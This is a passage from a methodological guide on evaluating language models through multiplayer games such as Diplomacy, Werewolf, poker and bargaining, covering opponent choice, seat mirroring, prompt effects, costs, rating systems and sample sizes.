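| Start from a late position with a short summary | The long record was the problem |

If none of these help, poor foresight is the most likely explanation. In the Civilization game, for example, the evaluator could reload a turn from well before the crisis and add a line about France's culture to every report. If the agent then responds, it had not been monitoring France's culture adequately, but if it reads the line and keeps trading, it has misjudged how much that culture matters.

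Restating the history also lengthens the prompt and draws attention to whatever it mentions, so a second version should restate equally accurate facts that don't bear on the choice. If both versions improve play by the same amount, the improvement probably came from the reminder to think rather than from the particular facts.

*Changing the end date* tests foresight more directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the evaluator can tell the model how its partner behaves, keep the history the same and vary only the chance of another round. Testing values such as 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 would show whether the model changes its move near the threshold of 0.5, which the tournaments couldn't show. In Cattle Trade, the evaluator could freeze an auction and change only the number of cards left in the deck. A player with foresight should save more of its money when many useful cards are still to come.

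*Shortened games* need more care because shortening may change the game itself, as in So Long Sucker. Keeping the rules and changing only the number of rounds is better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) did this with a collaborative task at 10, 20 and 30 rounds. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same, which suggests that it didn't depend on the original length of 20 rounds. Some of the weaker cooperators needed the extra rounds to sort out their misunderstandings, so a short test would have made them look worse.

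An arbitrary cut-off can penalise players who plan ahead. If an evaluator stopped Cattle Trade after 30 turns to limit costs, a player who had kept money for the late auctions would lose to one who had spent everything. The evaluator should tell players about any such limit at the start, or let some games run to their natural end and check whether the ranking changes.

Limits on reply length can do similar damage. In the study that Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected, the software cut off replies after 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). Some reasoning models reached the limit before giving an answer, and the software silently entered a fixed move for them. This invalidated the published profile of the model Kimi K2, because the record contained moves that the model had never chosen.

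## Setting up opponents, roles and rules

Before the first game, an evaluator has to set a reply limit and choose the other players, the tested model's role or rotation of roles, the rules for talking, and the prompt that explains the game. These settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In Diplomacy, changing only the prompt took one model from three wins in ten games to nine.

### Copies, weaker models and peers

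Copies of the tested model are the easiest opponents to arrange, and they are useful for checking whether the rules favour one side. If a model plays both sides and one side keeps winning, a difference in skill can't be the reason. For *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis and colleagues had six models play five games each against themselves. For five of the six, each side won two or three games. A side with a 75% chance of winning each game would still win two or three out of five about a third of the time, so one such result is weak evidence of balance, but five make an imbalance that large unlikely.

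Playing a model against copies of itself is a poor test of social modelling, though. The copies may coordinate only because they share habits, and a model may treat them differently from other players. In So Long Sucker, for example, Gemini stopped offering its "alliance bank" when it played against copies of itself.

Another option is to put the same weaker model in every other seat. In the Diplomacy benchmark by Duffy and colleagues, each tested model played against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that can run on a good home computer. This lets current and future models face the same opponents. But a high score may show only that a model can beat Devstral-Small, and Duffy and colleagues list the weak opponents among their study's limits. They would also have missed how differently Kimi-K2 behaved against o3 if they had used only such opponents.

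A mixed group of peer models is harder to beat and brings in more styles of play, but its members keep changing. Six of the 39 models in Kaggle's arena were retired in October 2026, so newcomers such as Gemini 4 Carbon never played them. Plomecka and colleagues count 293 pairings, out of 6,972 across the ten games, that never took place for this reason. A rating can still compare a new model with a retired one through opponents that both have played, but it can't show how the two would have bargained with each other.

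Only games against people can show whether a model's habits work on people, but people are the hardest opponents to standardise. They learn during the study, they may quit when they are losing, and they trust a player less once they know it is a program, as happened to Cicero. It may be best to run the full schedule against models and programs first, then have a smaller number of people play from the same starting positions.

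### A frozen reference set

*MINDGAMES* saved several of the best small entries from 2025 as the MindGames Reference Set, so that future agents could face the same opponents as that year's entrants. All of them are built on open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. The chosen entries combined high ratings with few rule-breaking errors, so a new agent can't do well just by waiting for its opponents to break the rules.

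A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule:

| Game | References | Games | How the schedule rotates | Margin of error on the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields | 3 | 30 | 3 opponents × 2 seats × 5 repeats | ±18 points |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 36 | 3 pairs of opponents × 3 seats × 2 seating orders × 2 repeats | ±16 points |
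| Codenames, a team game of one-word clues | 3 | 36 | 4 roles × 3 teammates × 3 repeats | ±16 points |
| Secret Mafia | 4 | 96 | 4 choices of which reference appears twice × 6 seats × 4 repeats | ±10 points |

The margins are 95% intervals for an agent that wins half its games. They are wider for a single role because the agent plays it in fewer games. Two of the six players in Secret Mafia are mafia, so an agent plays that role in about 32 of its 96 games, which gives a margin of ±17 points. It plays Detective in about 16, which gives ±24 points. The schedule can therefore rank agents roughly but gives little information about how well an agent plays Detective.

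The references keep the ratings they earned in the competition, and only the new agent's rating changes. The organisers did this because some agents in the competition's open stage had inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak baseline players kept online to fill empty seats. The random seeds are also fixed, so two runs of the schedule have the same seating, roles and order of matches.

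However, a frozen set of references becomes less useful as models improve. A leading model of late 2026 may beat all of them, and the schedule would then no longer separate it from other strong models. The set is also public, so a developer can train against it. It is small too. Secret Mafia has six seats but only five different players, counting the new agent, so one reference has to appear twice. The organisers found that ratings would need more than 15 active players to become stable, and they advise reading the Mafia result as a local estimate against these opponents.

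Anyone building a similar set should use open models or scripted programs, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts, leaving later evaluations without the same reference.

### Partners the model has never met

Like the agents trained on part of the rock-paper-scissors pool, one *MINDGAMES* team's agents overfitted, in its case to particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto. Testing with players held back from development can reveal such overfitting.

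*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a general method for testing agents with unfamiliar players. Melting Pot is a set of simulated worlds for agents that learn by trial and error. Developers may train agents in a world as much as they like, but the evaluators then add a "background population" of players the agents have never met. New players take much less work to produce than new games, and the researchers made over 80 test scenarios this way.

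The Melting Pot paper compares the problem to that of a company making self-driving cars, which doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot tests both cases. In *visitor* mode, the tested agents are a minority among strangers and have to pick up the local conventions. In *resident* mode, they are the majority, and the test is whether their way of cooperating survives the presence of a few unfamiliar players. A further mode uses copies of one agent for every player, which in effect tests what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

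Agents trained to maximise the group's reward often performed worse with unfamiliar players than agents trained to maximise their own reward, possibly because agents trained only with cooperators had never faced players who exploited them. Leibo and colleagues also suggest recording the background players' rewards, since a newcomer may do well by making everyone else worse off.

The Concordia Contest of 2024 applied the method to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results. The 25 teams all had to use the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed only on the software they built around it. Their agents talked and acted in five kinds of situation:

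- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over prices
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing games like the prisoner's dilemma

The teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios, with different settings and with partners withheld during development, such as naive altruists and players who cooperate only under certain conditions. On a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario (0) to the highest (1), the agents averaged 0.426. Only five did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, for negotiation or for discouraging antisocial behaviour.

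Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues suspect overfitting, which seems likely, but the contest changed the setting and the partners at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to the partners alone. To test how a model copes with strangers, an evaluator should first change only the partners, then the setting in a separate run. The contest is also weak evidence about current models, since Gemma 2 was small even in 2024.

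### Roles, seats and starting deals

Players' starting positions are rarely equal. In Dark Hex on Kaggle, the player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games. In Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues tested every model as France, which makes the models comparable but doesn't show how they would do as Russia, which was a weaker position when copies of Cicero played each other.

In a two-player game, the usual solution is to *mirror* each match: the players meet twice from the same starting deal and swap seats in between. Suppose the tested model is better than its opponent by m points a game, and the deal happens to favour the first seat by d points. The model's margins in the two games are

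$$m + d + e_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad m - d + e_2$$

where e₁ and e₂ stand for all other luck. The average is m + (e₁ + e₂)/2, so the advantage of the deal has cancelled out. Kaggle's scheduler mirrors matches like this, and if only one half of a pair has taken place, it keeps the other half on the list. The other luck remains. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that even with identical cards, two poker matches drift apart as the players make different choices and form different impressions of each other.

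In games with more seats, the tested model can play the same deal once from each seat. *Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a test on mahjong, a four-player tile game, in which each agent plays 25 deals from all four seats, for a total of 100 games. The four games from one deal are related, so the margin of error in the longer runs is calculated from variation between deals rather than between single games.

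The same study tested its schedule for mistakes by seating four identical copies of Mortal, a mahjong program, and labelling one the challenger. Each deal was played four times, with the challenger in a different seat each time. The copies make no random choices, so the deal plays out the same way every time, and the challenger should finish first, second, third and fourth once each. Over 32 games it finished in each place exactly eight times. Any other result would have meant an error in the seating or the scorekeeping.

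Matching also helps to compare players who never play each other. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which covers ten strategy board games for three players, tested three simple programs against language models. Each program faced the same opponents, with the same seeds and rules, and played in every seat twice. This makes it much less likely that a difference between the programs' scores comes from weaker opponents or better luck.

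Player names and their order also need to be randomised. Bailis and colleagues drew the eight players' names at random from a list of 17. They shuffled the order of names on each ballot because earlier work had found that models tended to pick the first or last option.

### Rules for talking

*The number of message rounds* limits how far a negotiation can go. Duffy and colleagues allowed three rounds per turn to save money, and all players wrote at the same time, so nobody could answer an offer made in the last round. A model that opens with an extreme demand and gives way slowly may need more than three rounds. Running a few games with six rounds would show whether the limit affects the ranking.

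*The speaking order* matters most in hidden-role games. Players in *Werewolf Arena* bid for the right to speak, from 0 ("I would like to observe") to 4 (somebody has addressed the player directly), and a tie usually goes to someone the last speaker mentioned. Bidding gives some models more speaking time than others, a difference that a fixed order removes. GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.13 times a round and Gemini 1.5 Pro's only 1.75 times, so the villagers facing GPT-4 probably had more evidence to use.

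Game Arena's Werewolf software lets researchers choose whether players speak in turn or all at once, and whether they vote in sequence or simultaneously. When players vote in sequence, the last voter can follow the majority, and a werewolf can wait until its partner is certain to lose before voting against it. Simultaneous voting is a better test of prediction because each player has to anticipate how the others will vote.

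*Private notes* help a model keep track of a long game, and they give the evaluator a record of its plans. The harness has to keep the notes out of the model's public messages. In the *MINDGAMES* competition, some mafia players gave themselves away because their reasoning leaked into what they said to other players. Notes don't always improve play. One team added a memory and deduction module to an untrained agent, and its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After training on examples from stronger models, the same design won 45% of its games.

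*Model names* should stay hidden, so players can't act on a rival's reputation. This may not be enough when one model plays all the werewolves and another plays all the villagers. Bailis and colleagues thought that GPT-4 and Gemini could recognise the opposing team by its writing style, because GPT-4 was wordy and formal while Gemini was brief and sarcastic. A villager could then find the werewolves without detecting any lies. The Clocktower games, in which each team consists of copies of one model, carry the same risk. Mixing models within each team removes this clue, but the team's result can then no longer be attributed to one model.

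### The prompt and the display

Duffy and colleagues noticed that many models ordered their units to hold position far too often. They rewrote the prompt three times to encourage attacks, and Mistral-Small changed its play each time:

| Prompt | Sample of the wording | Orders to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Minimal instructions | 58.9% |
| Mildly aggressive | "Support YOUR OWN attacks first" | 45.8% |
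| Encouraging risk | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Openly offensive | "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" | 24.1% |

With the last of these prompts, Devstral-Small, playing France, captured nearly twice as many supply centres as before and won nine games out of ten instead of three. Ten games is a small sample, but if the two prompts were equally good, a gap in wins that large would appear only about 2% of the time.

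It is hard to say which result better represents Devstral-Small, because three wins understates what the model can do and nine partly reflects the researchers' own advice on how to play. A game result therefore measures a model together with its harness, and an evaluator should report it with the full prompt and the software version. Kaggle's organisers treat a model with a changed harness as a new entrant. When they updated their harness, eight models had to start again, a restart involving 34,725 matches.

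*MEMO* (2026) provides similar evidence. It raised win rates substantially in five text games by improving only the models' context, without retraining them. Some of this context also helped in other games and with other families of models.

Duffy and colleagues ranked the models using the baseline prompt, to see how they play without extra guidance. This is reasonable, but small models gained the most from better prompts, so a ranking that used those prompts might show smaller gaps. Running part of the schedule with at least two wordings would show whether the models stay in the same order. The prompt should always state the goal. Game Arena's poker prompt tells models to maximise their expected winnings, because a model might otherwise play to protect its bankroll or to entertain.

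How the prompt presents the game also affects play. Devstral-Small's orders succeeded more often when the prompt repeated the possible moves in a short list, when it explained support orders with twelve examples, and when it left out the record of earlier orders. Leaving out that record is awkward for a test of social modelling, because the record shows who attacked whom and who kept their word. Duffy and colleagues removed it only from the prompt for writing orders, but an evaluator who shortens the prompt to improve the moves may also remove information that a player needs to judge the others.

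### Costs

Published costs per game vary almost a hundredfold. The Diplomacy figures below come from Duffy and colleagues, the Clocktower figure from Patel, and the rest from Plomecka and colleagues.

| Game | Total cost | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | $15,892 for 28,326 matches | $0.56 |
| Word Association | $7,049 for 9,612 matches | $0.73 |
| Diplomacy, testing Mistral-Small | $15 for 20 games | $0.75 |
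| Chess | $72,977 for 8,838 matches | $8.26 |
| Diplomacy, testing o3 | $250 for 20 games | $12.50 |
| Poker, 100 hands per match | $1,042,330 for 29,932 matches | $34.82 |
| Blood on the Clocktower | About $20,000 for 386 games | $52 |

The studies used different models, so the table is only a rough guide. Diplomacy looks cheap for such a long game because a small model controlled six of the seven players. Using o3 for all seven would have cost several times as much.

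Evaluators can save money by playing fewer matches between two models once it is clear which is better. Kaggle's scheduler gives every pair its full number of games until statistical confidence in which model is better reaches 95%, then cuts the number as confidence rises. Closely matched pairs used 96% of their allowance and very unequal pairs used 16%. Overall, this saved 62% of the matches. The method works well for ranking models, but it collects the least evidence on how a strong model treats a weak one, which may be what the evaluator wants to know in a bargaining or alliance game.

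### Replaying one position many times

Duffy and colleagues cut costs further by replaying single phases instead of whole games, a method they call *critical state analysis*. They restore a game to an important moment, change one thing, and play one phase, then repeat this 30 to 120 times. This takes about an eightieth of the tokens used by the same number of complete games, and 120 replays with small models cost less than $10. They ran their persuasion experiment with Turkey this way.

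Replays also remove much of the noise because they all start from the same position, whereas two complete games may differ by turn 10 for reasons unrelated to the experiment. But replays don't show what happens later, such as whether a lie that works in the replayed turn ruins the liar three turns afterwards.

It is tempting to replay one good position a great many times, but that measures the one position very precisely and says almost nothing about others. Suppose a model's success rate is 50% on average and varies between positions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With P positions and R replays of each, the standard error of its average success rate is

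$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{P} + \frac{0.21}{P R}}$$

where 0.04 is the variance between positions and 0.21 the variance between replays of the same position. For 120 replays of a single position, this comes to 20 percentage points. For ten replays of each of 12 positions, it is 7 points, at about the same price. The evaluator should also choose the positions by a rule set in advance, such as every turn in which a player breaks a promise, so that the most entertaining moments don't end up standing for the whole game.

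### A plan for a small study

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model bargains better than its predecessor and whether it uses the information in the other side's offers.

In this game, two players divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole set is worth 10 points to each of them. They alternate offers, each with a short message, for at most ten turns, and both get nothing if they don't agree. In a quarter of the games, both players value the same item most, so a player who assumes the other has opposite priorities will sometimes be wrong.

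The six opponents are four open models from different developers and two scripts. One script lowers its demand a little every turn, and the other repeats its first demand until the last turn. The evaluator leaves one of the models and one of the scripts out of all trial runs while writing the prompt. No player is told who its opponent is.

Each tested model plays the same 40 starting deals against each of the six opponents. It plays each deal twice, the second time with the other side's values and place in the turn order. That makes 480 matches per model (40 deals × 2 sides × 6 opponents), or 960 for the two models.

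**Number of games.** For each deal, the evaluator averages the difference between the two models' points, which gives 40 numbers. If their standard deviation is 1 point, the margin of error on the overall difference is 1.96/√40 ≈ 0.31 points. A pilot with five deals gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If it is 1.5 points, the same margin of error requires about 90 deals.

As an extra check, the evaluator reruns ten of the deals with a second wording of the prompt. The evaluator also stops 12 games after the opponent's second offer and makes two versions of each, one in which the opponent's offers suggest that it mainly wants books and one in which they suggest that it mainly wants hats. Each tested model then makes its next offer ten times per version. If its offers are the same in both versions, it isn't using the information about what the opponent wants.

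**Budget.** At Kaggle's average of $0.56 a match, or about 7 cents a reply, the costs are:

| Part | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 120 matches | $67 |
| Main schedule | 960 matches | $539 |
| Second wording | 240 matches | $135 |
| Replayed positions | 480 replies | $35 |
| Total | | $776 |

The study's cost would rise to about $1,800 if both tested models were as expensive per turn as Gemini 4 Carbon, which costs about 3.5 times the Kaggle average.

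## Turning game results into scores and ratings

In the bargaining study above, every match ends with a points total because the evaluator chose what each item was worth. Most games don't produce such a total, so the evaluator has to decide how to score a player who survived with two armies, or one who shared first place. That decision can change how a player should play.

### What counts as winning

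The three-player prisoner's dilemma in *MINDGAMES* lasts five rounds. In each round, the players talk, and then each player chooses separately for each of the other two whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs apply to each pair, so both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The player with the highest total at the end receives a reward of +1, and the others receive −1.

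If all three always cooperate, each earns 6 points a round and finishes with 30. If all three always defect, each earns 2 a round and finishes with 10. In both cases all three tie for first and receive +1, so the reward does not reflect the difference in points.

The rule also changes which plans succeed. These are the points from a single round:

| What the players do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
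|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All defect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1 defects against two cooperators | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate with each other, and all other choices are to defect | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Defecting earns a player more points whatever the others do. But in the last row, player 3 defects against everybody and still loses. Cooperating would leave player 3 even further behind, with 0 points to the others' 8. Any two players can make the third lose, as in "divide the dollar", so the game is largely about finding an ally.

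The five finalists in the small-model division apparently never tied for first place, although all three players in a game could have received +1 by cooperating throughout. The finalists filled 906 seats, enough for 302 games, and recorded 302 wins. Any shared first place would have produced more wins than games. The rating system may partly explain this. If it treats a three-way tie as a draw, equally rated players gain nothing from tying, while a player who wins alone gains rating points. One finalist, from a team whose trained agents tended to defect all the time, won only 5 of its 257 games.

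Duffy and colleagues score Diplomacy quite differently:

$$\text{score} = \text{years survived} + \text{supply centres held} + \text{years left at the time of a win}$$

The last term is zero for a player who doesn't win. Their games stop in 1925. Counting years from 1900, some possible results for France are:

| Result | Years | Centres | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |
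| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Survives with 17 centres | 25 | 17 | 0 | 42 |
| Survives with 1 centre | 25 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A win in the final year scores only one point more than finishing one centre short, and a player that survives with a single centre scores about half as much as an early winner. The score is therefore useful for comparing weak models that rarely win, but it also rewards caution. A model that risks elimination for a chance of victory may score worse than one that defends a few centres, even though only victory counts as winning under the rules of Diplomacy.

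The prisoner's dilemma reward depends entirely on how a player compares with its rivals. The Diplomacy score leaves out rivals' results, so France has little reason to give up a supply centre to stop a distant leader. The prompt should state whichever rule the evaluator picks, since otherwise the score may penalise a model for pursuing a different goal.

### Elo and TrueSkill

In the Elo rating system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, player A's expected score against player B is

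$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A is rated 200 points higher, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.76. Over 100 games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

After each game, player A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K sets how much a single game can change the rating. With K at 32, a player rated 200 points above their opponent gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing.

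Elo updates ratings after every game, which suits people because their skill changes over time. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve between matches, so Plomecka and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model to find the ratings that best explain all the results at once. It relates rating differences to win probabilities with the same curve as Elo. The ten games count equally, so bargaining, with 28,326 matches, doesn't outweigh chess, with 8,838. At least four of the top five models stayed in the top five under each of six other ways of combining the games.

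Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the rating of the weakest chess model, DeepSeek V3.2, at zero, so Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 1325 is its lead over that model and can't be compared with a human player's rating of 1325. In the ten-game ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon corresponds to an expected score of 59% against it.

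Elo's formula covers two players. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for matching players online, also handles teams and games with more than two players. It stores an estimate of each player's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. In *MINDGAMES*, a new agent starts with μ at 25 and σ at about 8.3. As the agent plays more games, μ changes and σ generally shrinks. TrueSkill treats a team's skill as the sum of its members' skills, and in a game with several players it uses the order in which they finish. *TextArena* (2025), which describes the platform that *MINDGAMES* runs on, reports that TrueSkill reached a reliable estimate faster than Elo in its tests.

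A rating's uncertainty is as important as the rating. In the unrestricted division of Codenames, the agent with the highest rating, 31.4, had played only one game, which it won. Its uncertainty (σ) was 6.7, compared with 1.4 for an agent rated 30.4 after 75 games. The organisers' minimum of 30 games kept the first agent out of the official ranking.

Adding up the members' skills is a questionable way to rate cooperation, because it can't account for partners who understand each other unusually well. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead rated pairs of models as Werewolf teams. Even with 31,472 games, 48% of the possible comparisons between pairs had no data, and the ranking was inconclusive. They then calculated how a team's win rate changes on average when one model replaces another. Adding Gemini 3 Pro raised the average win rate in every role, while the effect of adding Claude Sonnet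 4.5 depended on the role and on which model it replaced.

Ratings can also rank agents differently from total reward. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, an agent that wins 55% of 500 games totals +50, while one that wins 80% of 50 games totals only +30. In Secret Mafia, *MINDGAMES* found small models with positive ratings and total rewards near zero, and larger models with the reverse. This is partly expected, since an agent that plays only equally strong opponents wins about half its games, but other entrants' errors also contributed.

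### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Suppose agent A beats agent B in 90% of their games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. If every pair plays equally often, each agent wins half its games. Elo therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts an even result in every match, which is wrong by 40 percentage points each time. More games would only make the evaluator more confident that the three are equal.

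Such cycles are plausible wherever the best strategy depends on the opponent. Littman and Zinkevich report one in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, among programs that played two-player limit hold'em for 40,000 hands per pairing. BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 0.53 small bets a hand, where a small bet is the fixed stake in the early betting rounds. Monash BPP beat Teddy by 1.17, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 0.19. Even the smallest margin is more than six times its standard error.

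A fourth program, Hyperborean, beat all three. The organisers ranked the entrants by total winnings, which put BluffBot second with an average of +0.10 a hand, Monash BPP third with −0.03 and Teddy last with −0.46. If they had ranked by pairings won, these three would have tied for second. Monash BPP came close to breaking even because it won so much from Teddy, much as Grok 4's position on Game Arena depended on its results against GPT-5 mini.

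Some apparent cycles are noise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 games from their Werewolf results and found about two cycles per sample, but none in the full set of 31,472 games. An evaluator can check for cycles by publishing the head-to-head results beside the ratings and looking for pairings where the results differ from the ratings' predictions by more than chance would explain.

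### Copies, weak entrants and equilibrium ratings

Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. Add an exact copy of C to the three models in the cycle, and let every pair play equally often. The fitted ratings become:

| Model | Pool of A, B and C | After a copy of C joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −72 |
| B | 0 | +72 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

None of the models has changed. B's rating rose because B now has two opponents it usually beats, and A's fell because A now has two that usually beat it. The new ratings predict that B will beat A about 70% of the time, but A still wins 90% of their games.

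Near-copies are hard to avoid on a public leaderboard. The 39 models in Kaggle's ranking come from only four companies, and many are successive versions of the same model. Kaggle's scheduler could make the problem worse. With enough games in this pool, the ratings would place B above A with high confidence, and the scheduler would then run fewer of the matches that contradict that ranking.

Weak entrants also distort ratings. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, but A beats a weak model W 99% of the time and B beats it only 90% of the time, perhaps because B sometimes makes illegal moves. If A and B play only W, their ratings will differ by about 417 points, which implies that A would beat B 92% of the time. If they also play each other as often as each plays W, the gap falls to about 28 points. It's therefore important that models of similar strength play each other often.

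*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) proposes ratings that don't depend on how many copies are in the pool. It builds on 2018 work by David Balduzzi and colleagues, which treats evaluation as a game in which one imaginary player picks an agent and the other picks a task. An equilibrium between them determines how much each task counts.

The same idea works for contests between models. Suppose two coaches each enter one model, and the winner's coach takes a point from the other. In the cycle of A, B and C, the coaches' equilibrium is to enter each model a third of the time. A model's rating is its average result against this mix, which is 50% for all three. If a copy of C joins, the coaches enter either C or its copy a third of the time in total, and the ratings stay the same. The coaches never enter a model that loses to all the others,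 so beating it doesn't raise a model's rating.

The method still gives A, B and C equal ratings, so it can't predict their matches any better than Elo. It only prevents the number of copies from affecting which of them rates highest.

Liu and colleagues extend the method to three imaginary players, one choosing a question for language models to answer and two choosing the models. A three-player game may have many equilibria, and they are harder to compute, so the researchers add a rule that selects one equilibrium and counts near-identical options as one. They also simulated developers who keep adding whichever new model would rate highest. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skill that the questions tested most often, while under equilibrium ratings they improved across several skills.

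Kaggle's Werewolf rating uses a related method, in which one imaginary player picks a role and two others each pick a model. If model A wins 60% of its games as Seer and model B wins 50%, the player who picked A gains 10 points and the player who picked B loses 10. The player who picked the role also gains 10, and so prefers roles that separate the models. An ordinary equilibrium might put all the weight on one role, which would make the rating depend on the noise in that role's results. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore spread the weight over as many models and roles as the equilibrium conditions allow.

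The equilibrium ratings ranged from 0.10% for Gemini 3 Pro to −6.78% for GPT-5 mini, where 0% means breaking even in this imaginary contest. Elo ranked the eight models in the same order. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 had almost identical Elo ratings, 124 and 122, but the equilibrium ratings separated them slightly more clearly.

However, the calculation starts from each model's average win rate in a role across all opponents. If model A has a higher win rate as Seer than B, and B has a higher one than C, then A must also be ahead of C, so the method can't represent a cycle within a role. Weak werewolves in the pool would still inflate the villagers' win rates before the equilibrium calculation begins.

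Equilibrium ratings may also be the wrong choice when weak players matter, because they give no weight to easily beaten opponents. A company whose model will negotiate with ordinary customers needs to know how the model treats them, and these ratings would not show that.

### How many games are enough

Suppose a model wins 10 of 20 games. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.22$$

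so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. In a match between two models, that corresponds to a rating gap of up to 163 points in either direction. Halving the margin takes four times as many games:

| Games | Margin of error on an even record | Same margin as an Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±163 |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±69 |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±34 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±22 |

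The top model in a table also tends to look better than it is. If ten equally good models each play 20 games against a common set of opponents and win half on average, the best win rate among them will typically be about 67%. An evaluator who picks the leader of a small tournament should therefore retest it in new games before reporting how good it is.

Duffy and colleagues played 20 games per model, and the margins of error for several models overlap. Their graded score gets more information from each game than a count of wins would, since it distinguishes a player with 17 centres from one with 3. They suggest playing more games or letting each game run longer.

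Evaluators usually estimate a rating's margin of error by *bootstrapping*. They draw a new set of games at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fit the ratings again. They repeat this hundreds of times and measure how much the ratings vary. Hands that influence one another have to stay together, as do the rounds of a repeated game, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled whole 100-hand poker episodes.

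In Plomecka and colleagues' ten-game ranking, the intervals were about 14 Elo points wide, narrow enough to separate 693 of the 741 pairs of models. But bootstrapping only estimates how much the ratings would vary if the same models played more games of the same kind. In the example with the copy of C, B's predicted result against A would be wrong even if B's interval were tiny.

### Removing luck from the score

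Removing some of the luck can also make a score more precise without more games. One way is to mirror matches, which in poker means *duplicate deals*. In the 2006 competition that Littman and Zinkevich describe, two programs played 1,000 hands and then another 1,000 with the same cards and reversed seats. The organisers reset the programs between matches so neither could remember the cards.

If good luck in one match tends to be bad luck in the other, with a correlation of −0.5 between their results, for example, the variance of their average is half that of two unrelated matches, and the evaluator needs half as many hands for the same precision. Each pairing in the main tournament produced 20 such double matches, so the organisers could estimate the margin of error from the differences between their results, without assuming anything about individual hands.

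To remove more of the luck, Provost and colleagues use AIVAT, which estimates the luck in each hand and subtracts it from the player's result. Suppose a player has a 20% chance of completing a strong hand with the last card. AIVAT might estimate the position to be worth +80 chips if they complete it and −20 if they don't, which averages to zero at those odds. It then subtracts 80 from the player's result if they complete the hand and adds 20 if they don't.

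These corrections average to zero (0.2 × 80 = 0.8 × 20), so over many hands they don't favour either player. If the estimates of +80 and −20 are poor, the corrections remove less of the luck but still don't bias the score. AIVAT can also correct for random choices by a player whose strategy is known, such as GTO Wizard's program.

Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT reduces it to about a tenth. Playing 5,000 hands with GPT-5.3 cost $1,041. Without AIVAT, the same precision would have taken about 50,000 hands and cost roughly $10,000.

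No comparable tool exists for Diplomacy, where nobody can say what a position is worth once the players' promises are considered. In hidden-role games, the evaluator can at least remove the luck of role assignment by subtracting the role's average win rate from each result. This helps more when the roles are more unequal. In the six-player Mafia example with random votes, where the mafia win 87% of games, role luck accounts for about half the variance, so the correction would halve the number of games needed. It would barely help in Game Arena's Werewolf, because the designers adjusted the rules until the village won 57% of games when Gemini 3 Pro played every seat, down from 73% under the standard rules.

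### Separating failures from defeats

A model can lose because its opponent outplayed it, because it ran out of time, or because it kept making invalid moves. Suppose one model finishes 95% of its games and wins 45% of those, while another finishes 75% and wins 57% of those. If failures count as losses and the opponents never fail, both models win 43% of all their games, even though the first needs to play better and the second needs to finish more of its games.

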